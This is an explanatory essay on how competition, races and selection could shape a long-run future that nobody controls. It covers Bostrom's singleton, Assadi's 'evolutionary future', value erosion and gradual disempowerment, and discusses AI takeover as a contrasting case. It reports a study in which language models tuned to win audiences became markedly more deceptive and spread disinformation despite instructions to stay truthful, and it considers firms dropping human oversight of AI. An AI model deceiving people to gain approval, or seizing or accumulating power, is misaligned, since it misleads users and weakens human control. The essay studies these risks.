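# Competition, selection and futures that nobody controls

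## How competition can produce results that nobody chose

Competition between firms, states or AI systems can lead to a result that none of them wanted. Economists study such cases as collective action problems, and biologists study a related process, natural selection. Since the late 1990s, a small number of writers have asked whether the long-run future of civilisation could come about in the same way.

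Most writing on that future starts from the question of who will be in charge, humans or AI systems that have taken power from them. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares a takeover by AI with a takeover by one person or a small group using AI. Somebody ends up in charge in both cases, so the question leaves out a future that competition determines and nobody directs, which Assadi calls an evolutionary future in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. In December 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discussed a closely related idea in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, that people might lose their economic and political leverage without any machine seizing it.

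People can lose power without anyone else gaining it, though the two-way question is tempting partly because power looks like a fixed stock. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales shows that gains and losses match for only some sorts of power. If one party comes to dominate another, the other loses by definition. But when a researcher cures cancer, the researcher gains wealth and the options that come with it, and the patients also gain power to do things. Bales also mentions, before setting it aside to study takeover, a world in which AI systems work in so many places that people can no longer understand events well enough to shape them. People in that world have lost power, but no AI system need have gained it.

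*Influence* is making some difference to an outcome, whether or not it is the difference one intended. *Control* is the ability to bring about the outcome one aims at, so that a different aim would have produced a different outcome. It is easy to have a great deal of influence and very little control. People have achieved some large aims, such as landing on the moon and eradicating smallpox. But people in the 1870s had enormous influence on the present without controlling it. *The Choice Transition* observes that the modern world, with its nuclear weapons and climate change, hardly looks like what they hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

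### The trap

Suppose ten firms sell a similar product, and each decides for itself whether to run safety tests. A firm that skips the tests earns an extra 3 million, but it also causes accidents that frighten customers away from the whole industry, which costs each of the ten firms, including itself, 1 million. If all ten firms test, none of them gains or loses anything.

| Firms that skip | Each skipper ends at | Each tester ends at |
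|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 |
| 10 | −7 | – |

A firm that stops testing gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2, however many others already skip. Even the last firm in the table still testing improves from −9 to −7 by stopping. So all ten firms skip testing and end at −7, when they could all have had 0. This is a *multipolar trap*, a situation in which each actor's best choice leaves all of them worse off than an available alternative.

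Nobody in the story is confused, and nobody wants −7. Each firm fully controls its own tests and has some influence over the industry, since its decision changes every other firm's result by 1. But a firm that tries to bring about the safe outcome gets −9 for itself and −6 for its rivals instead.

Whether universal skipping hurts the firms depends on how many there are. With two firms and the same payoffs, each ends at +1, so there is no trap for the firms, though their customers may be worse off. With three firms, each breaks even, and with a hundred, each ends at −97. A single firm gains a net 2 by skipping in every case, so it could not tell which of these industries it was in by looking only at its own accounts.

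A fine of more than 2 for skipping would end the trap. A merger that put four or more of the firms under one owner would end it for that owner, because a skip at one plant would still earn 3 but would cost the owner at least 4 across all its plants. Both remedies work by changing what an individual decision-maker gains from skipping. An unenforced promise to test would leave that net gain at 2.

### The race

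The firms in the trap all suffer. A race has a winner, but even the winner may not get what it wanted. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They assumed that being first brings a very large advantage, and they note that the model also fits other technology races.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins,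 and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability decides the race, but when µ is small, a team can overtake much more capable rivals by taking fewer precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have settled on the same *s*, and one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it expects to gain ε*se*/µ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases disaster is now more likely by ε, so it expects to lose ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*en*), where reducing safety further no longer helps. The risk of disaster is therefore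 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

Two further versions let each team know its own capability, or everyone's. With µ set at 2, the formulas for the three versions give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
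| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity always increases the danger, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. Once teams learn their own capability, the weak ones cut their precautions the most. When all capabilities are public, a narrow lead makes the leader less careful. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity *e* (up to complete safety), because any more caution would tempt the runner-up to undercut it.

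There are exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. When both µ and enmity are low, making all teams' capabilities public can also be safer than having each team know only its own. With two teams and both numbers at 0.2, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 89% if they are private.

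The model's exact percentages deserve very little trust, because nobody has measured µ for any real technology, every team in the model is equally hostile to every other, and each sets its safety level in a single decision with no regulator watching. But the structure survives these simplifications, and it is the same as in the example of the ten firms. Five ignorant teams with enmity 0.5 each prefer a rival's success to a disaster by a wide margin, yet they settle at a safety level of 0.8, which carries a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. Because they all cut safety equally, each still has a one-in-five chance of winning the race, while its expected payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.48.

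Based on the formulas, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Sharing discoveries may lower enmity, but it also shows teams where they stand, which raises the risk in most versions of the race. Secrecy avoids that problem but, as they concede, makes trust harder to build.

### Selection

The firms and the racing teams at least make decisions. Selection can change a whole population in which nobody decides anything. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out what it requires in a summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, three things must hold:

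- the members of the population differ from one another (variation);
- the differences affect how well they survive and multiply (unequal success);
- offspring tend to resemble their parents in this respect (copying).

Nothing on the list mentions genes. Lewontin is explicit that cultural inheritance would do as well, and that the principle covers any entities with these properties, from molecules to whole populations. A firm whose methods spread when it opens new branches or when competitors imitate it meets the conditions, and so does a computer program that people copy more often the better it performs. (Whether selection on such things is strong is a separate matter. Lewontin himself complained that biologists had almost no direct evidence for selection on units larger or smaller than the individual organism, although many of them took it for granted.)

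Selection doesn't require scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Neither takes anything from the other, but if one divides faster, its share of the total population rises.

Suppose 1% of a population grows by 10% each period while the other 99% grows by 5%. The 1% could be firms that skip a costly precaution and spend the savings on expansion. The ratio of fast growers to slow growers starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, each period. After 50 periods the fast growers are still only about 9% of the total. They reach half after about 99 periods and 99% after about 198. Going from half to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to half because the ratio must grow 99-fold each time.

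No firm in this example changed its policy, and no careful firm was driven out. By period 198, the careful firms have grown to more than 15,000 times their original size. Yet the share of the industry that takes the precaution has fallen from 99% to 1%. The speed of this shift depends on the gap between the growth rates. If the careful firms grew by 7.5% instead of 5%, the others would need about 200 periods to reach half of the industry. The gap also has to last, and a lot can change over 200 periods.

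What spreads depends on the surroundings. Lewontin's review describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a simple mixture with an enzyme. When the mixture contained a substance that slows copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. In the same way, the careless firms above owe their success to a market that does not penalize carelessness.

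Success at spreading also does not imply any benefit to the larger whole. Lewontin counts tumours as a case of selection among cells, in which some cell types escape the body's controls, multiply fast and crowd out their neighbours. He describes radiation treatment and chemotherapy as ways of lowering the relative success of those cells. Like a fine on the ten firms, these treatments change which behaviour is rewarded, but they have to come from a doctor, who is outside the competition.

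### Moloch

The best-known attempt to treat all such cases as one phenomenon is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The essay takes Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where the ancient god, to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice children, stands for something monstrous in modern civilisation. It gives many examples (fourteen, by Zvi's count in *Moloch Hasn't Won*), including the prisoner's dilemma and rats that breed until an island paradise can barely feed them.

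One of these resembles the case of the ten firms. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month without pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. Then a farmer named Steve turns his filter off and earns $999, while the rest earn $699. Others copy him. Once four hundred farms have stopped filtering, Steve earns $600, less than the $700 he made when everyone filtered, so he urges the farmers to sign a pact to run their filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who leaves his filter off and earns $999.

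Alexander also imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen hates this, including the leaders, but it continues. This is a multipolar trap, like the fish farmers' problem, but here a general agreement to stop would hold, because once nobody expects enforcement, nobody has a reason to resume the shocks. The citizens therefore need only a way to all stop at once. The fish farmers also need someone to keep checking the filters, because each of them gains by cheating on an agreement as soon as it takes effect.

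Alexander's general statement, which the forum LessWrong quotes in its entry on the subject, is roughly that in a competition over one thing, a chance comes up to sacrifice another value for a little more of it. Those who take the chance prosper and the others die out. In the end everyone has the same relative standing as before, but the value is gone, and the process repeats with the next thing that can be given up. Batu El and James Zou found something like this pattern in language models, as Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* reported in October 2025. They tuned the models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and on simulated social media 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Nobody in the experiment asked for lies, but lying turned out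 to be a way to win the audience's approval. It is unknown how the figures would carry over to human audiences.

Critics have replied that the essay is too gloomy about people. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that it assumes complete selfishness, and that moving from 100% selfish to 95% goes most of the way to a happier result. As a rough check, suppose each of the ten firms gives a rival's loss 5% of the weight it gives its own. When a firm skips testing, it gains a net 2 and its rivals lose 9 between them. Subtracting 5% of 9 from its gain leaves 1.55, so the firm still skips. Testing becomes the better choice only if the firm weights its rivals' losses at more than 22%. A little kindness could still do a lot if, for instance, a few firms were willing to pay to punish those that skip.

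Although the name Moloch suggests a culprit, Alexander uses it to show that there isn't one. He writes that nobody believes in the demon, and that picturing the system as an agent is useful because it shows how little the system resembles one. An agent has aims, and one can bargain with it, threaten it or change its mind. The industry at −7 has no aim that anyone could change, since it is only ten firms, each with a sensible reason for what it does. *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue written in reply, objects that one could just as well invent a god called Mot and blame him for every problem that better technology would solve. This would explain nothing, since those problems remain mostly because science is hard. Why is it any better to blame a lack of coordination? One speaker answers that the idea draws much of its force from blatant failures, where everyone is stuck in a situation that nobody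 wants. That seems a fair limit on the word. It suits the fish farms, where one can say exactly which agreement is missing and who would gain from it, but it is much less useful for a general complaint that the world is not as good as it might be.

Alexander keeps returning to a "god's-eye-view", from which the remedy for each trap is obvious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world in which somebody occupies that position a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, and so would even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. All of these could solve global coordination problems.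 A singleton could fine the firms, or hold every team in the race to full precautions. It could also deal with selection by deliberately changing which traits succeed.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but he does not assume it would be good. He sees some benefit in competition among states, because a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its rivals and lose its people to them, or may learn from their example. A bad singleton would have no rivals, and its people would have nowhere else to go.

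## The case for a third category beside human control and AI control

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), published a year before *What is a Singleton?*, explains why the world might need a singleton. It argues against what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, which holds that because evolution has turned microbes into thinking beings and history has made many of those beings rich, the same processes will probably go on improving things. Bostrom answers that the past success may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, every thinking species would still look back on a record of progress, because it could only have evolved on a planet where life survived. And even if past progress was inevitable, it is not guaranteed to continue.

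### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, people learn to *upload*, which means scanning a brain in such detail that a computer can run the mind. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers then work out how to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and how to connect one person's modules to another's. Uploads whose modules follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. Renting a skill soon becomes cheaper than keeping it. An upload drops its own arithmetic module, then its language module, and finally rents an executive module to run its personal life. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking enjoy it, but they produce less and over time lose out to those who outsource.

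At the end there may be no whole minds left. Bostrom points out that companies and states already do complicated things, although most people assume that they feel nothing beyond what their members feel. An economy of modules could be enormously productive but, like a company without staff, have nobody to enjoy the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious. Whole minds might survive if modules work well only with partners tailored to them and the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind, but Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on that.

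In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives without most of what makes it worth having. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In future, non-stop repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output may succeed instead.

This sounds far-fetched partly because people today are so bad at maximising their offspring. A man who cared only about that would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and very few men do, because our tastes evolved in conditions that no longer exist. Human reproduction is also slow, which has let the economy outgrow the population and raise average incomes. Uploading would remove this limit. If a mind copied itself once a week, and each copy did the same, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them after a year. No economy could grow that fast, so incomes would fall until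 most minds could no longer afford to copy themselves or spend much on hobbies.

Bostrom doubts that showing off would preserve much play or art. A poem or a party may advertise its maker's qualities, much as a peacock's extravagant tail advertises health because only a healthy bird can grow one. But many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Auditors might also certify an upload's abilities by direct inspection, much as lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches. And a display that uses up resources need not be worth anything in itself. At their potlatch ceremonies, chiefs of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth.

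### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

If the world is heading toward one of these scenarios by default, Bostrom sees two ways to protect what he calls *eudaemonic* agents, which keep their consciousness and their interests beyond work. One is to stop their fitter rivals from appearing, and the other is to change which traits succeed.

He thinks prevention would fail. Error-correcting codes could make every copy of an upload exact, but new characters would also come from learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules. Only a static society could rule all of these out. Besides, some people alive today would copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead, and no ethical policy could eliminate them.

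That leaves the second option. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds, so that outsourcing went on only where it brought the greatest returns. Bostrom gives three reasons for involving a government rather than relying on people who value eudaemonic lives to pay for them. They might lose their wealth to more productive rivals, through open robbery or influence over legislation. Their values might drift over the generations. And although a million people might all want such lives to exist in the distant future, each would find that one contribution made almost no difference, and would spend the money on something else.

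One country acting alone would struggle to sustain such a policy. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and one taxes outsourcing and grows by 3% a year while the other does not and grows by 4%. After 500 years, the first has less than 1% of their combined output. Selection is then acting on the two countries instead of on the people inside the first.

Yet the first country, like the careful firms in the earlier example, has kept growing. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. An agent can lose its resources until it dies out, or it can keep them while its share of the total shrinks towards nothing. He counts the second as a disaster too, because the rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that the smaller party could keep its property indefinitely, and in this example the larger country is about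 125 times the size of the smaller one.

A singleton has no outside rivals, so selection at a higher level cannot penalise its policy. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could keep evolution under control. He suggests that even a general war over resources might produce one if the winners formed an alliance that nobody could leave, but this would be a destructive and dangerous way to get there.

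Bostrom's argument supports the claim that if selection is strong and works against what people value, no ordinary state, company or movement can overrule it. He says there is no strong reason to think that the future *fitness landscape*, biologists' term for the relation between traits and success, will be hostile to what people value, or that it won't be. Even so, the conditional claim is enough to challenge a list of possible futures that includes only human rulers and AI rulers.

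### Assadi's definition

In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview about his paper, Assadi explains that people usually give three reasons the future might not be good. There may be nobody powerful left to make it good, humans may be in charge and pursue bad or mediocre goals, or AI systems may be in charge and pursue goals of their own. He adds a fourth, the *evolutionary future*, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical model is agriculture, which spread because farmers could outnumber and outfight foragers.

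"Almost no one" needs a reference point, and Assadi picks the actors who were dominant before the competitive process began. The world must differ persistently and significantly from the one they would have brought about if they had been able to choose. Their successors' opinions are irrelevant, because approval of a world does not show that anybody steered towards it. Minds that had evolved to love overwork would presumably approve of a world of overwork, and Assadi expects the inhabitants of almost any future to find that future reasonable.

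The definition excludes two sorts of future. The first is a compromise. Suppose one bloc wants nature reserves on 80% of the world's land, another wants them on 20%, and they settle on 50%. Neither gets what it wanted, but each prefers the deal to a breakdown of talks. Assadi calls a future chosen if it lies within the *bargaining range* of the previously dominant actors, the set of deals that all of them would accept. The second is competition set up for a purpose. Elections and regulated markets have losers, and nobody knows the winners in advance, but a society may want them for exactly that reason.

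The definition does not specify whether the outcome is good. Competition could lead, without any steering, to a world that the earlier actors would gladly have chosen. By the paper's wording, this is not an evolutionary future, because people would have chosen it. In the interview, however, Assadi says his main concern is whether anyone had a real chance to choose, and here no one did. The two tests usually give the same result, but only the interview's test is about whether people had control rather than luck.

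### How competition could settle the future

In the first of two routes Assadi describes, competition reaches a stable equilibrium. At present, new technology keeps changing which practices win, so none stays dominant for long. If technology eventually stopped improving, whatever worked best at that level could take over and remain dominant indefinitely. In the interview, he gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Under fixed laws of nature, there is probably a best way to do most things, such as a minimum amount of energy needed to cool a room, and progress must slow as engineers approach that limit.

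On the second route, competition changes what the actors want. Even if somebody later gains the power to choose, competition will already have shaped what they want. Assadi's main example is a population of digital minds, whose owners or creators could copy and edit them quickly. Minds that did their jobs better would multiply. They might concentrate harder, take more joy in work or feel more fear of failure, and lose whatever did not help, as whales lost their feet. Competition could also change what settlers spreading through space want, if those who cared only about spreading went fastest.

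The modern world doesn't look much like this, as Assadi admits. Many countries restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks relaxing the rules would make those countries more competitive. Many features of constitutions and religions last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. But he gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. The first is that it comes partly from wealth, since people living far above subsistence can afford to do unprofitable things. If economic growth ends while population growth continues, that surplus will disappear. The second is that it comes partly from the speed of change. Practices now go out of date before the best of them can spread everywhere, as when generals prepare for the last war, but if change slowed, selection would have time to finish.

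The first reason is weaker for biological humans than for software. People may go on having few children, and in the interview Assadi treats it as an open question whether the most fertile groups must eventually dominate. The case is easier to make for digital minds, because a few willing copiers would be enough.

### Three ways out

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

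A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Over the long run, political units have tended to grow, from bands of foragers to superpowers, yet no state has ever ruled the whole world. States might merge voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. If a country that already had 15% made a comparable leap, it might end up with about 95%. The government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a tiny fraction of the time for which the Earth can still support life.

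**Strong multilateral coordination** would also control competition, without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers monitored one another, and no outside authority had to enforce the rules.

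States find this harder because they hide information and cannot bind themselves to agreements. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could skip the war and give the first country 60% of what they would have fought over. But those gains would make it stronger, and it could then demand more. Possible remedies that Assadi mentions include deposits that governments would forfeit by cheating, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build jointly to enforce an agreement on both sides.

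A programming contest in 2015 shows one difficulty with such machines. Entrants had to write inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look honest to expert readers but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because a neural network's inner workings may be no more transparent to the system itself than our brains are to us.

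A **strong defensive advantage** would make agreement unnecessary, because an actor that can ignore its rivals and still keep its place in the future is under little competitive pressure. Some foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islanders, were in this position before ships could reach them, while farmers spread across the continents. Something similar may return in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have cut groups of galaxies off from one another. A patient group could compete hard until it was safe and only then live as it liked, if it still wanted to.

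Assadi's list is closer to Bostrom's conclusion than it looks. Bostrom counts even a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so coordination strong enough to hold back competition permanently would probably qualify. The real addition is defence, which protects against only one of the two ways of being outcompeted. The islanders kept their islands, but farmers took nearly everything else. Defence can therefore ensure that most of the world's resources are used well only if defenders with good values hold most of them when the defences are established.

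### The lower bound

Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation. If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all of them fail, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that they all fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He proposes no numbers, so these are illustrative. In this example, the chance of no lasting world government is 70%. Without one, the chance that strong coordination also fails is 60%, and if both are missing, the chance that defence is not strong enough is 50%. This gives a lower bound of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%.

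These figures assume that people neither die out nor lose power to uncontrolled AI before competition can determine the outcome. Assadi corrects for this by multiplying by the chance that neither happens first. If there is a 20% chance that one of them does, the bound falls to 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168, or about 17%.

The exercise is meant to show how confident one has to be to dismiss the whole idea. Bringing the first product below 1% requires 99% confidence that at least one safeguard will hold. A 79% chance for each of the three safeguards is enough (0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21 is about 0.009), but each later chance assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. One would have to think coordination 79% likely in a world that had already failed to unite, and the rivalry that prevented a world government might well prevent coordination too.

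The weak point is the word "certain". Assadi presents this certainty as a view one may take, and says it is hard to see how an evolutionary future could be avoided if all three conditions failed. But even if nothing can stop competition, the world may not move in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition might happen to favour things most people like, or selection might be too weak to outweigh chance and imitation. The table holds the chance that all three safeguards fail at 21% and varies what follows.

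| Chance of an evolutionary future if all three fail | Chance if at least one holds | Overall | With a 20% chance of extinction or AI takeover first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 21% | 17% |
| 100% | 10% | 29% | 23% |
| 50% | 0% | 10.5% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 15% |

The first row is Assadi's bound. The second shows why it is only a lower bound, since a world government could exist and still fail to restrain competition. In the other two rows the true probability is below 21%, so the bound no longer holds. For someone with no view on the first column, the formula gives a lower bound of zero. The calculation is useful for organising a disagreement, but it cannot determine how strong selection is or what it favours.

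### Value erosion

An evolutionary future might be pleasant. The bad version is called *value erosion*, a lasting and drastic loss of what is worth having, caused by competitive pressure. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) introduced the idea by generalising from the AI race. It argued that intense competition can lead decision-makers to sacrifice not only safety but any human value that reduces competitive performance. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said the pressure spreads because once one group has an advantage, the others must eventually either adopt its ways or lose their resources to it.

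Dafoe suggests that global economic competition is already eroding privacy and relative equality. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022), a handbook chapter, adds an example from Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Whatever the merits of that reply, a company with a foreign rival can use it against almost any restriction.

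Dafoe contrasts such *structural* risks with misuse and accidents. After a misuse or an accident, one can usually identify somebody who, with better motives or more care, could have prevented the harm shortly before it happened. But it is hard to fault any one person or group for the harms of the combustion engine, which include urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and climate change. This is a good practical reason to treat uncontrolled futures as a separate category, because somebody who looks only for a villain or a faulty machine will tend to overlook them.

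One objection is that life has become longer, richer and freer over centuries of advancing technology and competition. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come about because machines made human labour more productive and states grew stronger by having educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces labour instead of complementing it, the same competition could start to harm people. He offers this as a possible explanation and says that the subject needs much more study. Still, it weakens the objection considerably, because past good results are poor evidence of what will happen once their cause has gone.

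### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), is the best-known account specific to AI, and it starts from Dafoe's conjecture about labour. They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, whether a machine or a whole economy, gives humans what they want. In their view, economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned today for two reasons. People steer them explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to function, which keeps them implicitly tied to human interests.

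Kulveit and his co-authors consider the implicit tie more important and easier to overlook, since nobody has ever lived without it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and wages and other payments for labour are about 60%, so firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do before it dies out with them. If AI can do all this work, the ties weaken, and people also lose much of the leverage behind their explicit choices. A strike, for example, does not threaten an employer who does not need the strikers. Countries that live on oil revenue hint at what might follow, because governments that depend less on their citizens' taxes tend to be less responsive to them.

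Competitive pressure starts the replacement. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that lets AI systems decide, and rival states face the same choice. Those that keep close oversight eventually lose their place to competitors that give it up. This can begin before people compete directly against machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably first compete against teams of humans and AI. If such a team works more efficiently than unaided people but its work fits human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while humans still take part in all of it.

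Kulveit's group argues that a healthy part of society may not correct an ailing one, because influence between the parts can run in either direction. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to shape laws and public opinion. If the state taxes those companies and supports everyone else, people gain an income but come to rely on a government that no longer needs them. The result could be *relative* disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic decisions falls towards zero, or *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities. All of this could happen even if each AI system followed its instructions.

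It is less clear that nobody would end up in control. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers the hope that laws will keep protecting people who have lost their leverage. Those laws would need an enforcer. If the enforcer is another AI, it matters whether that AI cares about humans. The enforcer could also be a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Either way, people's safety would depend on the aims of AI systems. If those systems could jointly decide to spare people, the world would be under AI control. It would belong in the third category only if they could not do this, because any system that left resources to humans would lose its position to one that did not.

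Critics have attacked the scenario from two sides. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it too deterministic, because its feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The expectation of powerful AI could itself cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank.

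This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, but mostly gives reasons they might fail. The criticism is a weaker argument against the third category, because people can oppose an outcome without controlling what happens instead. A long struggle between movements, companies and states could easily end somewhere that none of them wanted. Jedlička himself says that such conflicts could make a trajectory branch, reverse or jump, which makes the future harder to predict without putting anyone in charge of it.

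The other line of criticism is more hopeful. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that human decision-makers can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could do much better. People who handed decisions to it might end up with more effective control over their situation, just as a patient with a good surgeon has more control over whether she recovers than one who operates on herself. The essay also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond. It may be too late to stop an AI takeover or a coup by the time it is visible, whereas people could study disempowerment as it unfolded and use powerful AI to help address it.

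Delegation preserves control as long as the delegate would act differently if its principal wanted something different. But competition may limit what even a loyal delegate can do. An aligned adviser to one of the ten firms in the safety-testing example could explain the trap perfectly and would still have to report that the firm would lose money if it were the only one to test. Good advisers would help most if they also made agreements easier to reach and enforce, which is Assadi's second condition. Dafoe thinks having more time could help or hurt, since gradual erosion may be easier to observe and manage than a sudden catastrophe but may also never attract enough attention until the new values are entrenched.

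### A kind of future, or a leftover?

Assadi raises the objection that his own definition seems to cover nearly every disaster. A collective action problem hinders nuclear disarmament. Pandemics and climate change also involve such problems, as does asteroid defence, since each country would rather others paid for it. If a nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change or an asteroid killed everyone, one could blame a failure to cooperate for an outcome that almost no one would have chosen.

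He reserves the term for continued, uncontrolled competition in a world where people do not go extinct soon. That is reasonable, since people cannot compete if they are extinct. The change must also be persistent and significant, which excludes smaller failures. An overfished bay, for example, is a collective action problem, but it does not alter the direction of the world. The definition leaves some cases unclear. Climate change may or may not qualify, depending on how large and lasting its effects turn out to be.

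AI takeover is harder to classify. If racing companies build a system that seizes power, competition has caused an outcome that almost no one would have chosen, yet Assadi's formula excludes it from the third category as a separate possibility. His second route includes futures in which competition reshapes digital minds and one of them later takes charge. The reason for treating these cases differently is unclear. The problem arises because a single label is used for both how the world got onto its course and who can change that course now. In a race that ends in takeover, nobody is in control until an AI seizes power. The clearest members of the third category are futures in which nobody ever gains control, as on Assadi's first route.

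One could also object that the category is only a leftover. "Human control" and "AI control" each describe who is in charge, while "almost no one would have chosen it" describes only an unwanted outcome. Things grouped by what they lack need not resemble each other, so there may be no theory that applies to exactly this group, just as there is none for exactly the animals that are not elephants.

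The definition avoids this complaint because it also specifies a cause. In an evolutionary future, whoever declines an advantageous practice falls behind those who adopt it. If a world government passed a well-meant law with terrible consequences, the future would be unwanted but not evolutionary. The proposed cause has testable consequences. The same practices should keep spreading even if new leaders with different aims replace the old ones, and anything that reduces performance should dwindle, whether it is privacy, leisure or safety. The remedies also differ from those for a bad ruler or a misaligned AI. Changing one actor's values would do little, while each of Assadi's three conditions removes or weakens the penalty for declining an advantageous practice.

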